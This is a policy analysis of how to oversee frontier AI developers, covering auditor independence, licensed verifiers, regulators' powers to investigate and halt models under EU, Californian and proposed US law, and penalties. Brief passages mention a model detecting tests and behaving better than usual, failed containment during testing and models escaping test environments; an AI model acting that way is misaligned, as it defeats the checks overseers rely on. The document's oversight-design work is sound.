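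The new rules made auditors 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the difference came from incentives and not from hiring more honest people.

The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. This result makes the study especially useful to someone drafting a law, because audits that improved reports without changing behaviour would be of limited value.

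Since the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, nobody can say how much each contributed. A law that copied only one of them might achieve much less, and adding more inspections might not make up the difference. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a related experiment in which the same four economists arranged for the Gujarat regulator to inspect randomly chosen factories about twice as often. They found little effect on average pollution. Inspectors left to their own judgement had already been concentrating on the worst factories.

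### Applying the result to AI developers

Central payment of auditors would be easy to copy. Illinois already lets its emergency management agency charge large frontier developers a share of the cost of administering the act. The state could collect auditors' fees in the same way and assign each developer an auditor from an approved list. If every developer paid $4 million a year, the charge would be less than 0.1 per cent of Developer A's $6 billion research budget.

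Back-checks are harder because there are so few developers. Suppose an auditor in Gujarat falsified ten readings and the regulator repeated one reading in five at random. The chance that all ten escaped would be

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11,

so the auditor would have an 89 per cent chance of being found out. An AI auditor who wrote one dishonest report a year would escape four times in five at the same rate of checking. With only a handful of developers to oversee, the regulator should repeat part of every audit instead of all of a few.

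Back-checks also depend on what the second team can repeat. An engineer can put another probe in the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. Similarly, a second team can rerun a model's hacking exercises if the first saved the software and settings. The team cannot check a judgement that A's safety margin is wide enough in this way, since two honest experts may disagree about it. Back-checks would therefore work best on test results and company records. Unlike a chimney, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

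Random assignment is less useful when only three or four firms can do the work, because each will audit the same developers again and may want other work from them. An auditor new to a developer may also need months to understand its systems. Assigning auditors for fixed terms of two or three years would be a reasonable compromise.

The factories in Gujarat had reason to fear honest reports because the regulator could close a plant that broke the pollution limits. Accurate audits would probably change AI developers' behavior less if the official who read them had no power to act on bad results.

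### Competition among verifiers

Supporters of licensed verifiers expect competition to improve verification. King argues that no developer wants a verifier known to be slow or incompetent, and that the Department of Commerce could revoke the licence of one that did biased or shoddy work. Fathom likewise wants competing organisations to improve their methods, and wants them to lose their licences if their work "does not hold up in the field".

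But the developer, as the customer, also has reason to avoid a strict verifier. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett and colleagues, found this pattern in car emissions tests in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and drivers whose cars failed were more likely to go elsewhere next time. Competition made the service better for drivers but harmed the public, who breathed the pollution.

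Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* likens AI auditors to financial accounting firms, whose record is not entirely reassuring. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for providing it with other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and banning those auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Legislators could adopt both measures for AI auditors before a scandal occurs.

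The threat of losing a licence deters verifiers from being lenient only if the government can detect leniency. A bad financial audit often comes to light when the company runs out of money. But a lenient AI verifier might approve weak safeguards for years without any catastrophe, so its record would look as good as a strict verifier's. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report each year on the verifiers' independence from the industry. That report might expose a pattern, but only repeated tests could show that a particular verifier had missed something.

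Verifiers assigned by the state could still compete on accuracy if the regulator gave more work to those whose results held up best in back-checks.

### Too few qualified evaluators

AI evaluation is a small profession, which Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes as growing but still young. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California lawmakers are grappling with evaluators' conflicts of interest and with the difficulty of auditing a technology that has no single purpose. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, wants governments and the leading developers to set up committees to write these standards.

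The EU's Code of Practice already allows for the shortage of qualified evaluators. Signatories must generally have independent outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk, but a developer that searches early and finds nobody qualified may go ahead without them. It must then account for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment. The exception is sensible in the short term, but it also means developers lose little if the supply of evaluators never grows.

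A rough calculation suggests the number of people needed is manageable. If five developers each release four major models a year, and testing each model takes 15 people five weeks, the testing would require 1,500 person-weeks a year, or about 33 full-time staff. Placing six evaluators inside each company would take another 30. At $500,000 each, the 63 people would cost about $32 million a year.

Auditors and evaluators are hard to recruit because developers want the same people and can offer shares as well as salaries. A public body tied to civil service pay would struggle to compete, which is a practical argument for using private organisations and paying them from a central fund. Legislators can also phase in the duty to undergo checks, starting with the few largest developers.

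*FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, treats outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work "when implemented in appropriate contexts". It says the right mix depends on matters such as how close a model is to a dangerous level of capability and what expertise the company has in-house. Those are good criteria for deciding where scarce evaluators should spend their time, but the regulator should apply them, because a developer that is overconfident about its own staff will also underestimate its need for outsiders.

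### Secrets and capture

Outside evaluators could leak a developer's secrets or become targets for spies. The added risk depends on what the evaluators can access. If 500 of A's own staff can already copy a model's weights, giving six evaluators the same access increases the number of people who can do so by about 1 per cent. Most tests do not need the weights, because an evaluator can question the model through the same interface as A's engineers.

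A verifier that works for several rival developers is a greater concern, because it would hold unredacted records from each. The law could require the most sensitive documents to stay on the developer's premises and bar any one person from working on competing companies within a set period. Too little access is also dangerous, because the public may take a reassuring result from a weak test as proof of safety.

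Evaluators who work inside a company every day may also come to see its problems as its managers do. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University professor, to review its supervision of banks. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the bankers they supervised, and one person he interviewed reported seeing this within three weeks of starting the job.

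Selection by the state does not prevent this, since the New York examiners were public employees. Rotating auditors may help. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, examined thousands of audits of factory labour conditions. Auditors recorded fewer violations when they had visited the factory before and when the factory's owner paid for the audit. Auditors were not assigned at random, so part of the difference may reflect which factories got which auditors, but the result on payment agrees with Gujarat's.

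The American nuclear regulator stations its own inspectors at power plants and normally limits each to seven years at one site. AI companies change much faster than power plants, so two years would be a better limit for an embedded evaluator. If terms overlapped, a new evaluator could learn about the company's systems from the old one instead of depending on the company to explain them.

Temporarily banning evaluators from taking a job with their host company afterwards would also protect their independence, but it would discourage applicants in a field that already has too few. The state could reduce this effect by paying evaluators for part of the waiting period. It could also keep a small team outside the companies to repeat some of the embedded evaluators' tests, since these testers would not have to share an office with the engineers whose work they had criticised.

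## Giving the regulator power to investigate, order changes and stop a model

An evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw in a model can usually only report it. Somebody else needs the legal power to make the developer fix the flaw, or to keep the model off the market until it does. Such powers range from sending a company questions to shutting down a training run. The more a power costs the developer and its customers, the more evidence the regulator should need and the sooner the developer should get a hearing. A workable scheme might look like this:

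| Power | Trigger | What the regulator must show | How the developer can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request information | A need to check compliance | The question concerns a legal duty | Ask a court to narrow the request |
| Inspect the model | Documents leave a doubt, or officials suspect a serious risk | A specific reason for the doubt | Dispute the terms of access beforehand |
| Order a correction | A breach or a failed safeguard | The breach or failure probably exists | Hearing first, then court |
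| Restrict or withdraw the model | A serious danger that a correction cannot remove in time | Good evidence of the danger, and why a milder order would not do | Hearing first, or within days in an emergency; then court |
| Halt training or internal use | The same danger in an unreleased model | The same | The same, with sensitive evidence kept secret |

A regulator should be able to question a developer without first suspecting a breach, because it often needs the answers to know whether to suspect one.

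Halting training comes last because it lets the state intervene before there is any product to regulate. Withdrawing a released model can be more expensive, because it interrupts every hospital, bank and software company that relies on it. Developers regularly save copies of a half-trained model, so they can resume a halted run from the latest one. If Developer A's $420 million training run takes 100 days, a week's halt wastes about $29 million of computing.

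An order to stop a model is useless if the company cannot carry it out. Newsom's September order therefore asked for advice on a "kill switch", which the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) describes as an emergency shutoff. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, switching it off there stops every agent that depends on it, wherever they are working. The switch would not affect a copy of the weights on someone else's computers.

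### The EU procedure, from Article 90 to Article 93

The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026 and include evaluating a model before its release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel has to set out its facts and reasons. The alert gives the office grounds to investigate but does not oblige it to act. Complaints can also start a case, and 高 describes separate channels for the public and for companies that build on another developer's model.

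Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. The office may first talk to the developer informally, in what the act calls a structured dialogue.

Article 92 requires the office to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it runs its own tests on a model. A request for access must also give reasons and a deadline.

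Article 93 lets the Commission "request" changes, and it can fine a developer that ignores the request. As adopted in 2024, the article lists three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk
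- restricting the model's supply, withdrawing it or recalling it

The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. If A has skipped its safety testing, the Commission can fine A for the breach but apparently has to evaluate the model before it can request specific safeguards. The third item doesn't require an evaluation. The Commission need only find the measure "necessary and appropriate", so the test for ordering a safeguard is clearer than the test for ordering a recall. A court would probably require the Commission to show that a milder measure would not have worked, but the drafters could have written that requirement into the article.

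Before the Commission imposes a measure, the developer normally has at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent. It can then challenge the decision in the EU's General Court within about two months. The measure stays in force during the challenge unless a judge suspends it to prevent serious and irreparable harm. European courts rarely count lost revenue as irreparable, so the developer would probably have to comply while the case continued.

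The procedure does not expressly let the Commission halt training or internal use. Restriction, withdrawal and recall concern supply to the market, and the act largely exempts models that a company uses only for its own internal processes. The Commission could argue that limiting A's internal use of a model is a measure to reduce risk, but that argument is much weaker if A keeps the model to itself than if it also sells it.

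### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm, which represents model developers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

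Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. It sent the questions to some developers of the most advanced models, whom Virkkunen did not name. She said the Commission had left out others because it was already in close contact with them.

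A separate set of requests about copyright went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

The security questions make sense given the summer's break-ins, but the list, as Virkkunen described it, does not cover how developers contain models during testing. OpenAI's containment safeguards failed during testing before the attack on Hugging Face.

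In EU competition law, a company that declines to answer a simple request faces no fine until the Commission issues a formal decision. Euractiv describes a similar escalation under the AI Act, where a developer that ignores a first request receives a second and risks a fine if it ignores that too. The extra step is reasonable for a routine check but would delay the regulator in an emergency.

By mid-September, the Commission had openly used the mildest of its powers and then warned developers that it could use the strongest. On 1 September, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quoted Virkkunen as saying that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply. Ten days later, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict,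 withdraw or recall models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

### California's lawsuits and AB 1's emergency orders

California has no comparable procedure. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can sue a developer for a penalty, but no official can order a safety change. The Attorney General can subpoena documents under a general power to investigate suspected violations. The Attorney General might also ask a court for an injunction under the state's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices. Even if the court granted the injunction, it would only require the developer to follow the statute and its own framework.

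AB 1 would let the Office of Emergency Services act without going to court first. According to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the agency could issue an emergency order to contain a critical safety incident or to require disclosure of information relevant to one. Disclosure orders would make the state less dependent on companies' voluntary reports.

If the regulator can issue an order only after an incident, it cannot act when a model is dangerous but nothing has gone wrong yet, for instance when a new test shows that the model can help make a pathogen. Bauer-Kahan told Newsweek that the state would be able to shut models down "if the risks are too high", which suggests a broader trigger than the one in her office's summary. The summary does not specify how much evidence the regulator would need, how long an order could last or how a developer could appeal.

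Mowshowitz strongly supports AB 1 on the expectation that the legislature will fix its technical problems. Appeals should be among the first things it settles. If the statute provided no appeal, a developer could still ask a California court for a writ of mandate, the general procedure for challenging official decisions, but could not count on a quick ruling without a deadline in the statute.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

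The FRONTIER Act requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the unredacted copy to the under secretary of commerce. The under secretary can also demand an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, for example to reproduce a verifier's findings or to see what changed after an incident.

The federal Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in, would have to ask a court for an injunction to require an ordinary correction, because no official could order one directly. The bill requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a court could order developer A to install a safeguard it promised in its framework.

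In an emergency, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. This power applies when there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the U.S. House of Representatives text defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material, so on a literal reading the secretary could act whenever one exists, even if the harm might be years away. A developer would answer that "imminent" must mean the harm is close, since otherwise the word adds nothing. Both readings are plausible, but the first would give the secretary much broader power.

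The secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too close. If both sides used all the time available, an order against Developer A would run as follows:

- Day 0: the secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once.
- Day 10: A's time to ask for a hearing runs out.
- Day 40: the secretary's time to decide the case runs out, 30 days after A's request.
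- Day 45: the provisional order lapses unless the secretary has replaced it with a final one.
- Day 135: the final order lapses unless the secretary has renewed it on the basis of new findings.

The secretary, or an officer the secretary chooses, conducts the hearing. The government must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a standard the bill does not define. A can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which may set it aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Judges applying that test ask whether the official's decision was reasonable on the evidence, not whether they would have made the same one.

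The secretary can issue narrow orders that restrict a model for certain users or purposes, or forbid its use without a named safeguard. Unless it provides otherwise, an order also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and any new model trained largely on its outputs, so A could not avoid the order by distilling the model and renaming the copy.

| Power | EU AI Act | SB 53 | AB 1 (bill) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
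|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request information | Commission | Attorney General, by subpoena under general law | Office of Emergency Services, about incidents | Under secretary |
| Inspect the model | AI Office | Nobody | Embedded evaluators | Licensed verifiers, for the largest developers |
| Order a correction | Commission | Perhaps a court, under general law | Unclear outside an emergency | Court, at an attorney general's request |
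| Restrict or withdraw the model | Commission | Nobody | Office of Emergency Services | Secretary of commerce |
| Halt training or internal use | Not expressly provided | Nobody | Office of Emergency Services | Secretary of commerce |

### Anthropic's draft bill

Under a rival federal proposal, a judge would decide whether to stop a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes the proposal as a discussion draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers and that Politico published on 16 October 2026. The Department of Commerce would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

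The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary stop a model first and show later that the decision was reasonable, while Anthropic's draft leaves the model in use until a judge is personally persuaded that it is dangerous.

Under the draft, the court would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Critics objected to this test, and Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that it doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. A statute that lists only the harms of an order gives a cautious judge a reason to refuse one in a close case, even though the judge would still hear about the model's danger because Commerce has to prove it.

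Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make it harder for a court to block a model than it is now, because it would bar state legislatures and courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk. Hashim adds that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. He credits the draft with good provisions on company security and with ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research, and says the FRONTIER Act lacks both.

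Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the language on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. He did not explain why a court should decide first. Hashim's explanation is that Anthropic now wants protection from the executive branch, which had targeted it. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of its models.

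That reason is self-interested but fair. A company that has been through such a dispute knows that officials can use a safety power to punish a firm they dislike. An independent judge is the usual protection against this. But the draft is wrong to require the judge's approval before even a brief stop, when the danger may be greatest and the evidence weakest.

### Acting before harm

Other safety regulators have made serious mistakes both by intervening too little and by intervening too much. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the American aviation regulator estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the design. The regulator let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people, and the regulator grounded the aircraft three days later.

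In March 1989, the Food and Drug Administration found traces of cyanide in two grapes after a caller threatened to poison Chilean fruit. It detained all fruit arriving from Chile and advised people not to eat what was already in the shops. Inspectors found no more poisoned fruit and the agency lifted the ban within days, but growers lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Learned Hand's comparison of a precaution's cost with the harm it prevents also helps to show when an early stop is worthwhile. Suppose suspending A's model for 45 days would cost the company and its customers $3 billion. If the feared catastrophe is a pandemic costing $1 trillion, the suspension pays for itself when it lowers the chance of that pandemic by at least

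$3 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.3 per cent.

If the order blocked only biology questions, at a cost of $10 million, a reduction of 0.001 per cent would be enough to justify it. The full suspension would not be justified even if it were certain to prevent a cyberattack that just reached the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage. A regulator should therefore start with the narrowest order that removes the danger, and the statute should require it to explain why a narrower one would not work.

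Since nobody can measure such small chances reliably, the drafter should choose carefully what the regulator has to prove. A law that required officials to show that a catastrophe is more likely than not would stop them from ever acting on a 1 per cent risk of a pandemic, although almost everyone would want them to. The law could instead require them to show that a safeguard has probably failed, or that a model has probably escaped its test environment, which they can do using logs and repeated tests. The legislature would decide in advance that either event justifies a temporary stop.

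### Speed and a fair hearing

American constitutional law can allow a regulator to act before holding a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago's health inspectors seize and destroy poultry they considered rotten without holding a hearing first, because the food was dangerous and the owner could sue afterwards. Courts now weigh what the owner stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the government's need for speed. A prompt hearing after the order makes up for much of the protection the owner loses by not having one beforehand.

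The FRONTIER Act's hearing is not prompt enough, because a developer could lose 40 days of sales before the secretary rules on its objections. If the secretary then let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no court could review the evidence, because the bill allows earlier challenges only on constitutional grounds. The secretary could not repeat the order on the same facts, but a single provisional order could still ruin a product launch without a judge examining the reasons for it.

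Requiring court approval first need not be slow either, since federal judges can grant a temporary restraining order the day the government asks for one. The delay under Anthropic's draft would come mainly because Commerce has to prepare a detailed case and the court has to decide every technical question afresh.

A better statute would combine the two approaches. The regulator could stop or restrict a model on its own authority for 14 days, the usual limit for a restraining order that a federal court issues without hearing the other side. To extend the order, it would need a judge to find that the safeguard had probably failed or that the danger was probably real. The judge would first hear the developer and, if necessary, an expert chosen by the court. In the meantime, the developer would have to preserve its logs and give the regulator access to the model, so that both sides could argue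 from evidence.

### Political misuse

The official who can stop a model will usually be a politician's appointee. The president chooses the secretary of commerce, and California's governor chooses the director of the Office of Emergency Services. Under the FRONTIER Act the secretary must consult the under secretary for AI security, but may issue an order without that official's agreement. If Commerce has published relevant testing methods, the secretary must apply them before issuing a final order. A provisional order does not need a technical assessment.

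The bill has some protections against abuse. The secretary must send each order to the responsible committees of Congress within three days and publish every final order, with redactions. But the secretary need not publish provisional orders, so a model could be off the market for six weeks with no official explanation. The statute should require at least a short public notice naming the model, the restriction and the general reason.

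The bill also makes emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. This would stop a president from using a vaguer law to avoid the hearing and the time limits. It would do little against an official who gave a different reason, such as military procurement or foreign policy.

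Officials can also misuse a power by not using it. A government that is close to one developer, or that fears losing a race with China, might ignore a warning about that developer's model. The FRONTIER Act does not require the secretary to reply, even when a licensed verifier refers an imminent catastrophic risk. If the law required the secretary to decide within a few days and send Congress written reasons, Congress would learn of any decision not to act.

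### A missing safeguard in Europe and California

Suppose A promises in its framework that a filter will block dangerous biology requests in every version of its model. A releases the model on 1 March. On 10 March a university researcher finds that the filter is missing from the interface that other companies' software uses. Nobody appears to have exploited the gap.

In the EU, the researcher can complain to the AI Office. The Commission might give A two weeks to answer questions, and the office might then spend three weeks testing the model. If A then took its ten working days to respond, the Commission could request the filter at the end of April. A would more likely fix the problem after the first question, and the Commission could then accept A's commitment to keep the filter in place and make it binding. If A refused and the danger looked urgent, the Commission could shorten the hearing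 and restrict the interface until A had repaired it.

Under SB 53, A is breaching its duty to follow its framework because the filter is missing, and its model report may also be misleading. The gap is not a critical safety incident, because it has caused no harm and the model has deceived nobody, so A need not report it. The researcher can tell the Office of Emergency Services, but the office cannot order A to fix the problem. The Attorney General can sue for a penalty, but the model can stay on sale while the case proceeds. A could also delete the promise from its framework, publish a justification within 30 days and carry on without the filter. That would not excuse the earlier breach, but it would end A's duty to use the filter.

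Under AB 1, A would have had to assess the model before release, and an embedded evaluator might have noticed that one interface lacked the filter. If neither the assessment nor the evaluator caught the problem, the state's options would depend on how broadly the trigger for emergency orders is read. On a narrow reading there is no incident to contain, so the state might be left with much the same lawsuit as under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services could suspend the model if the trigger is read broadly, but that would be an excessive response to a fault that A's engineers might repair in a day.

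AB 1 would handle the case better with an ordinary correction order. The office could give A 48 hours to switch the filter on or close the interface, and hold a hearing within that period if A disputed the facts. A few dozen test requests would show whether the filter was missing, so nobody would have to estimate the chance of a biological attack. If A missed the deadline, the office could order the interface closed and leave the rest of the model running.

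## Choosing the enforcer and setting the penalties

Developer A would take more care over its biology filter if it expected someone to notice the gap and make it pay a penalty. That expectation depends on which body enforces the law, how many capable people that body employs and how large a penalty it can obtain.

### Which body should enforce the law

SB 53 leaves enforcement to California's Attorney General, who has to persuade a court to impose a penalty. Voters elect the Attorney General separately from the governor, so the office can sue a company that the governor would prefer to leave alone. The office has experienced trial lawyers, but SB 53 gives it no evaluators to judge whether a developer tested a model properly. Court cases are also slow. Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and a contested case could last for years. Several of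 California's attorneys general, including Becerra, later sought higher office, which may make a case that attracts headlines more appealing than one about missing test records.

In New York, an office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports and can write rules, while the Attorney General sues over most violations. The department has enforced cybersecurity rules on banks and insurers since 2017 and already requires them to report attacks within 72 hours. That experience is useful for judging how well a developer guards its model weights, but much less useful for judging a test of a model's biological knowledge. Frontier AI could also remain a sideline in a department whose main job is to keep banks and insurers sound.

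An executive agency can employ technical staff and impose fines itself, as the European Commission does through its AI Office. The office sent its first formal requests three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler, but the Commission usually takes much longer to impose a fine. Under the EU's separate law on online platforms, it opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. The Commission also negotiates trade with Washington, so a large fine on an American developer would be partly a political decision.

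The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. The secretary of commerce would appoint this official, according to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan, and could presumably dismiss one who was too strict. The department's main purpose is to promote American business, so it is an awkward place for a safety regulator. Congress had the Atomic Energy Commission both promote and regulate nuclear power, but split the agency in 1974 because the two aims conflicted. As a partial remedy, the bill would let state attorneys general who opt in sue for penalties even if the federal government did not want to.

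A new independent regulator would work only on AI safety. Its members could serve fixed, staggered terms, so that no single governor or president chose them all. But setting one up takes time. California's voters created an independent privacy agency in November 2020, with a budget of about $10 million a year. It could not begin enforcing its rules until July 2023, and it issued its first fine under the state's main privacy law in March 2025. Fixed terms also protect federal regulators less than they used to. In 2025, President Trump dismissed members of several independent agencies before their terms ended, and the Supreme Court let him keep them out of office while they challenged their dismissals.

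Frontier AI is changing too fast for a legislature to wait four years for a first fine. A practical choice is to put a specialised unit inside an existing agency, give it a protected budget, and let the attorney general sue without the agency's consent. If the unit works well, the legislature can make it independent later. AB 1 similarly builds on the Office of Emergency Services, and Mowshowitz lists a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center among the bill's provisions.

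### Staff, budgets and pay

The EU unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff when its powers began, as Stan reported in July 2026. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech technology site, reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase this to 160 by 2030. According to the article, the present team will probably act mainly on complaints, and half the requested staff would be enough for systematic enforcement. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, also describes criticism within Europe of the pace and funding of enforcement.

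If five developers each release four major models a year, testing them all would take about 33 full-time staff, using the same assumptions as for outside evaluators. That would leave the EU unit three people for everything else, including reading safety frameworks. If the unit had 160 staff, the same tests would occupy about a fifth of them.

California has planned for less. The legislature expected SB 53 to cost the Office of Emergency Services a few million dollars a year, and $3 million would pay for six specialists at $500,000 each. Ziosi concludes that the state needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. AB 1 would require much more money because the office would have to assign evaluators, receive reports within an hour and defend its emergency orders in court.

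Gluck explains that New York charges large frontier developers a share of the full cost of running its programme, and that a developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without paying. If an office of 40 specialists cost $20 million a year and five developers shared the bill equally, each would pay $4 million, or 0.02 per cent of Developer A's revenue. Because the charge is compulsory, it does not give developers the influence of a client who can take its business elsewhere. It also protects the office from budget cuts by the legislature, provided the money goes straight to the office.

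Funding alone will not attract staff if civil service rules limit what the office can pay. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, well under what a frontier developer pays an experienced researcher. Congress faced a milder version of this problem in 2002 and exempted the Securities and Exchange Commission from the usual scale so that it could pay more. An AI regulator needs the same exemption. It still could not match the shares that developers offer, but it would not have to if some people preferred public work at a reasonable salary.

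### How large the fines are

The maximum penalties differ enormously. The figures for Developer A assume $20 billion of annual revenue and a training run that cost $420 million.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Who imposes it | Maximum for Developer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | $600 million |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Court, at the Attorney General's request | $1 million |
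| RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Court, at the Attorney General's request | $1 million, then $3 million |
| RAISE Act, developer's ownership statement | $1,000 a day if missing or false | Department of Financial Services | $90,000 for 90 days |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | Court, at the Attorney General's request | $42 million, then $126 million |
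| FRONTIER Act (bill) | $1 million per violation per day | Federal or participating state attorney general brings the case | $90 million for 90 days |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | Not specified in the sponsor's summary | $450 million for 45 days |
| AB 1 (bill) | Not specified in the author's summary | Not specified in the author's summary | Unknown |

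One SB 53 violation would cost A at most 0.005 per cent of its revenue. The bill originally allowed penalties of up to $10 million, but late amendments cut the maximum to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly. New York's legislature had passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, before the governor's amendments reduced them to about California's level.

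SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation. If A skipped eight of the 20 hacking exercises in its framework, the state could allege one violation or eight, but even eight would cost A only $8 million. The penalties also apply only to large frontier developers. If B became a frontier developer with its next model and had $200 million of revenue, it would have to publish a model report but could not be fined under the act for not publishing one.

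A fine based on a percentage of turnover adjusts to the size of the company, but a conglomerate could pay a huge fine because it also sells advertising, and a laboratory with no sales would pay nothing without a minimum. The EU's €15 million alternative covers the laboratory with no sales, but it is severe for a small firm, at more than 8 per cent of B's revenue. SB 1047's penalty depended on the cost of computing, so it would have shrunk as training became cheaper. It also applied only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

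The FRONTIER Act's daily fine gives a developer a reason to correct a continuing breach quickly. It works better for a missing document than for a single false statement to an official, which could be treated as a breach lasting only one day. The bill should specify that a false statement remains a breach until the developer corrects it.

### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a fine deters a calculating offender only if

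p × F > G,

where p is the probability that the offender has to pay, F the size of the fine and G the gain from breaking the law. Dividing both sides by F gives the lowest probability that would deter, p > G ÷ F. If the gain exceeds the fine, even certain punishment is not enough.

Suppose A could save $20 million by skipping its biological tests, or gain $100 million by releasing a model a month before its safeguards are ready. The table shows how likely A must be to pay the maximum fine for each violation to stop being profitable.

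| Law | Maximum fine for A | To deter a $20 million gain | To deter a $100 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% | 17% |
| FRONTIER Act, 90-day breach | $90 million | 22% | Impossible |
| SB 1047, first violation | $42 million | 48% | Impossible |
| SB 1047, later violation | $126 million | 16% | 79% |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | Impossible | Impossible |
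| SB 53 | $1 million | Impossible | Impossible |

These rates are too optimistic, because regulators rarely impose the maximum. The Commission could have fined X up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover, but the actual fine was €120 million for several breaches. Suppose an AI regulator notices half of all breaches, proves 60 per cent of the cases it brings and obtains half the maximum on average. A's expected fine in the EU would then be

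0.5 × 0.6 × $300 million = $90 million,

which would not deter a gain of $100 million.

Nobody knows the rate of detection, but there is reason to think it is low. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says that much of what is known about the recent loss-of-control incidents comes from the companies' voluntary reports. A developer that kept quiet might have escaped notice. Better checks that raised the chance of detection from 10 to 50 per cent would increase the expected penalty as much as multiplying the fine by five, and would also find more of the dangerous models.

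Fines affect companies' behaviour in at least one industry. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. After a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds the following year, because other mills concluded that the regulator was serious. Warnings without a fine had no detectable effect. The result may not fully apply to AI, where a regulator oversees a handful of companies and may go years without a case.

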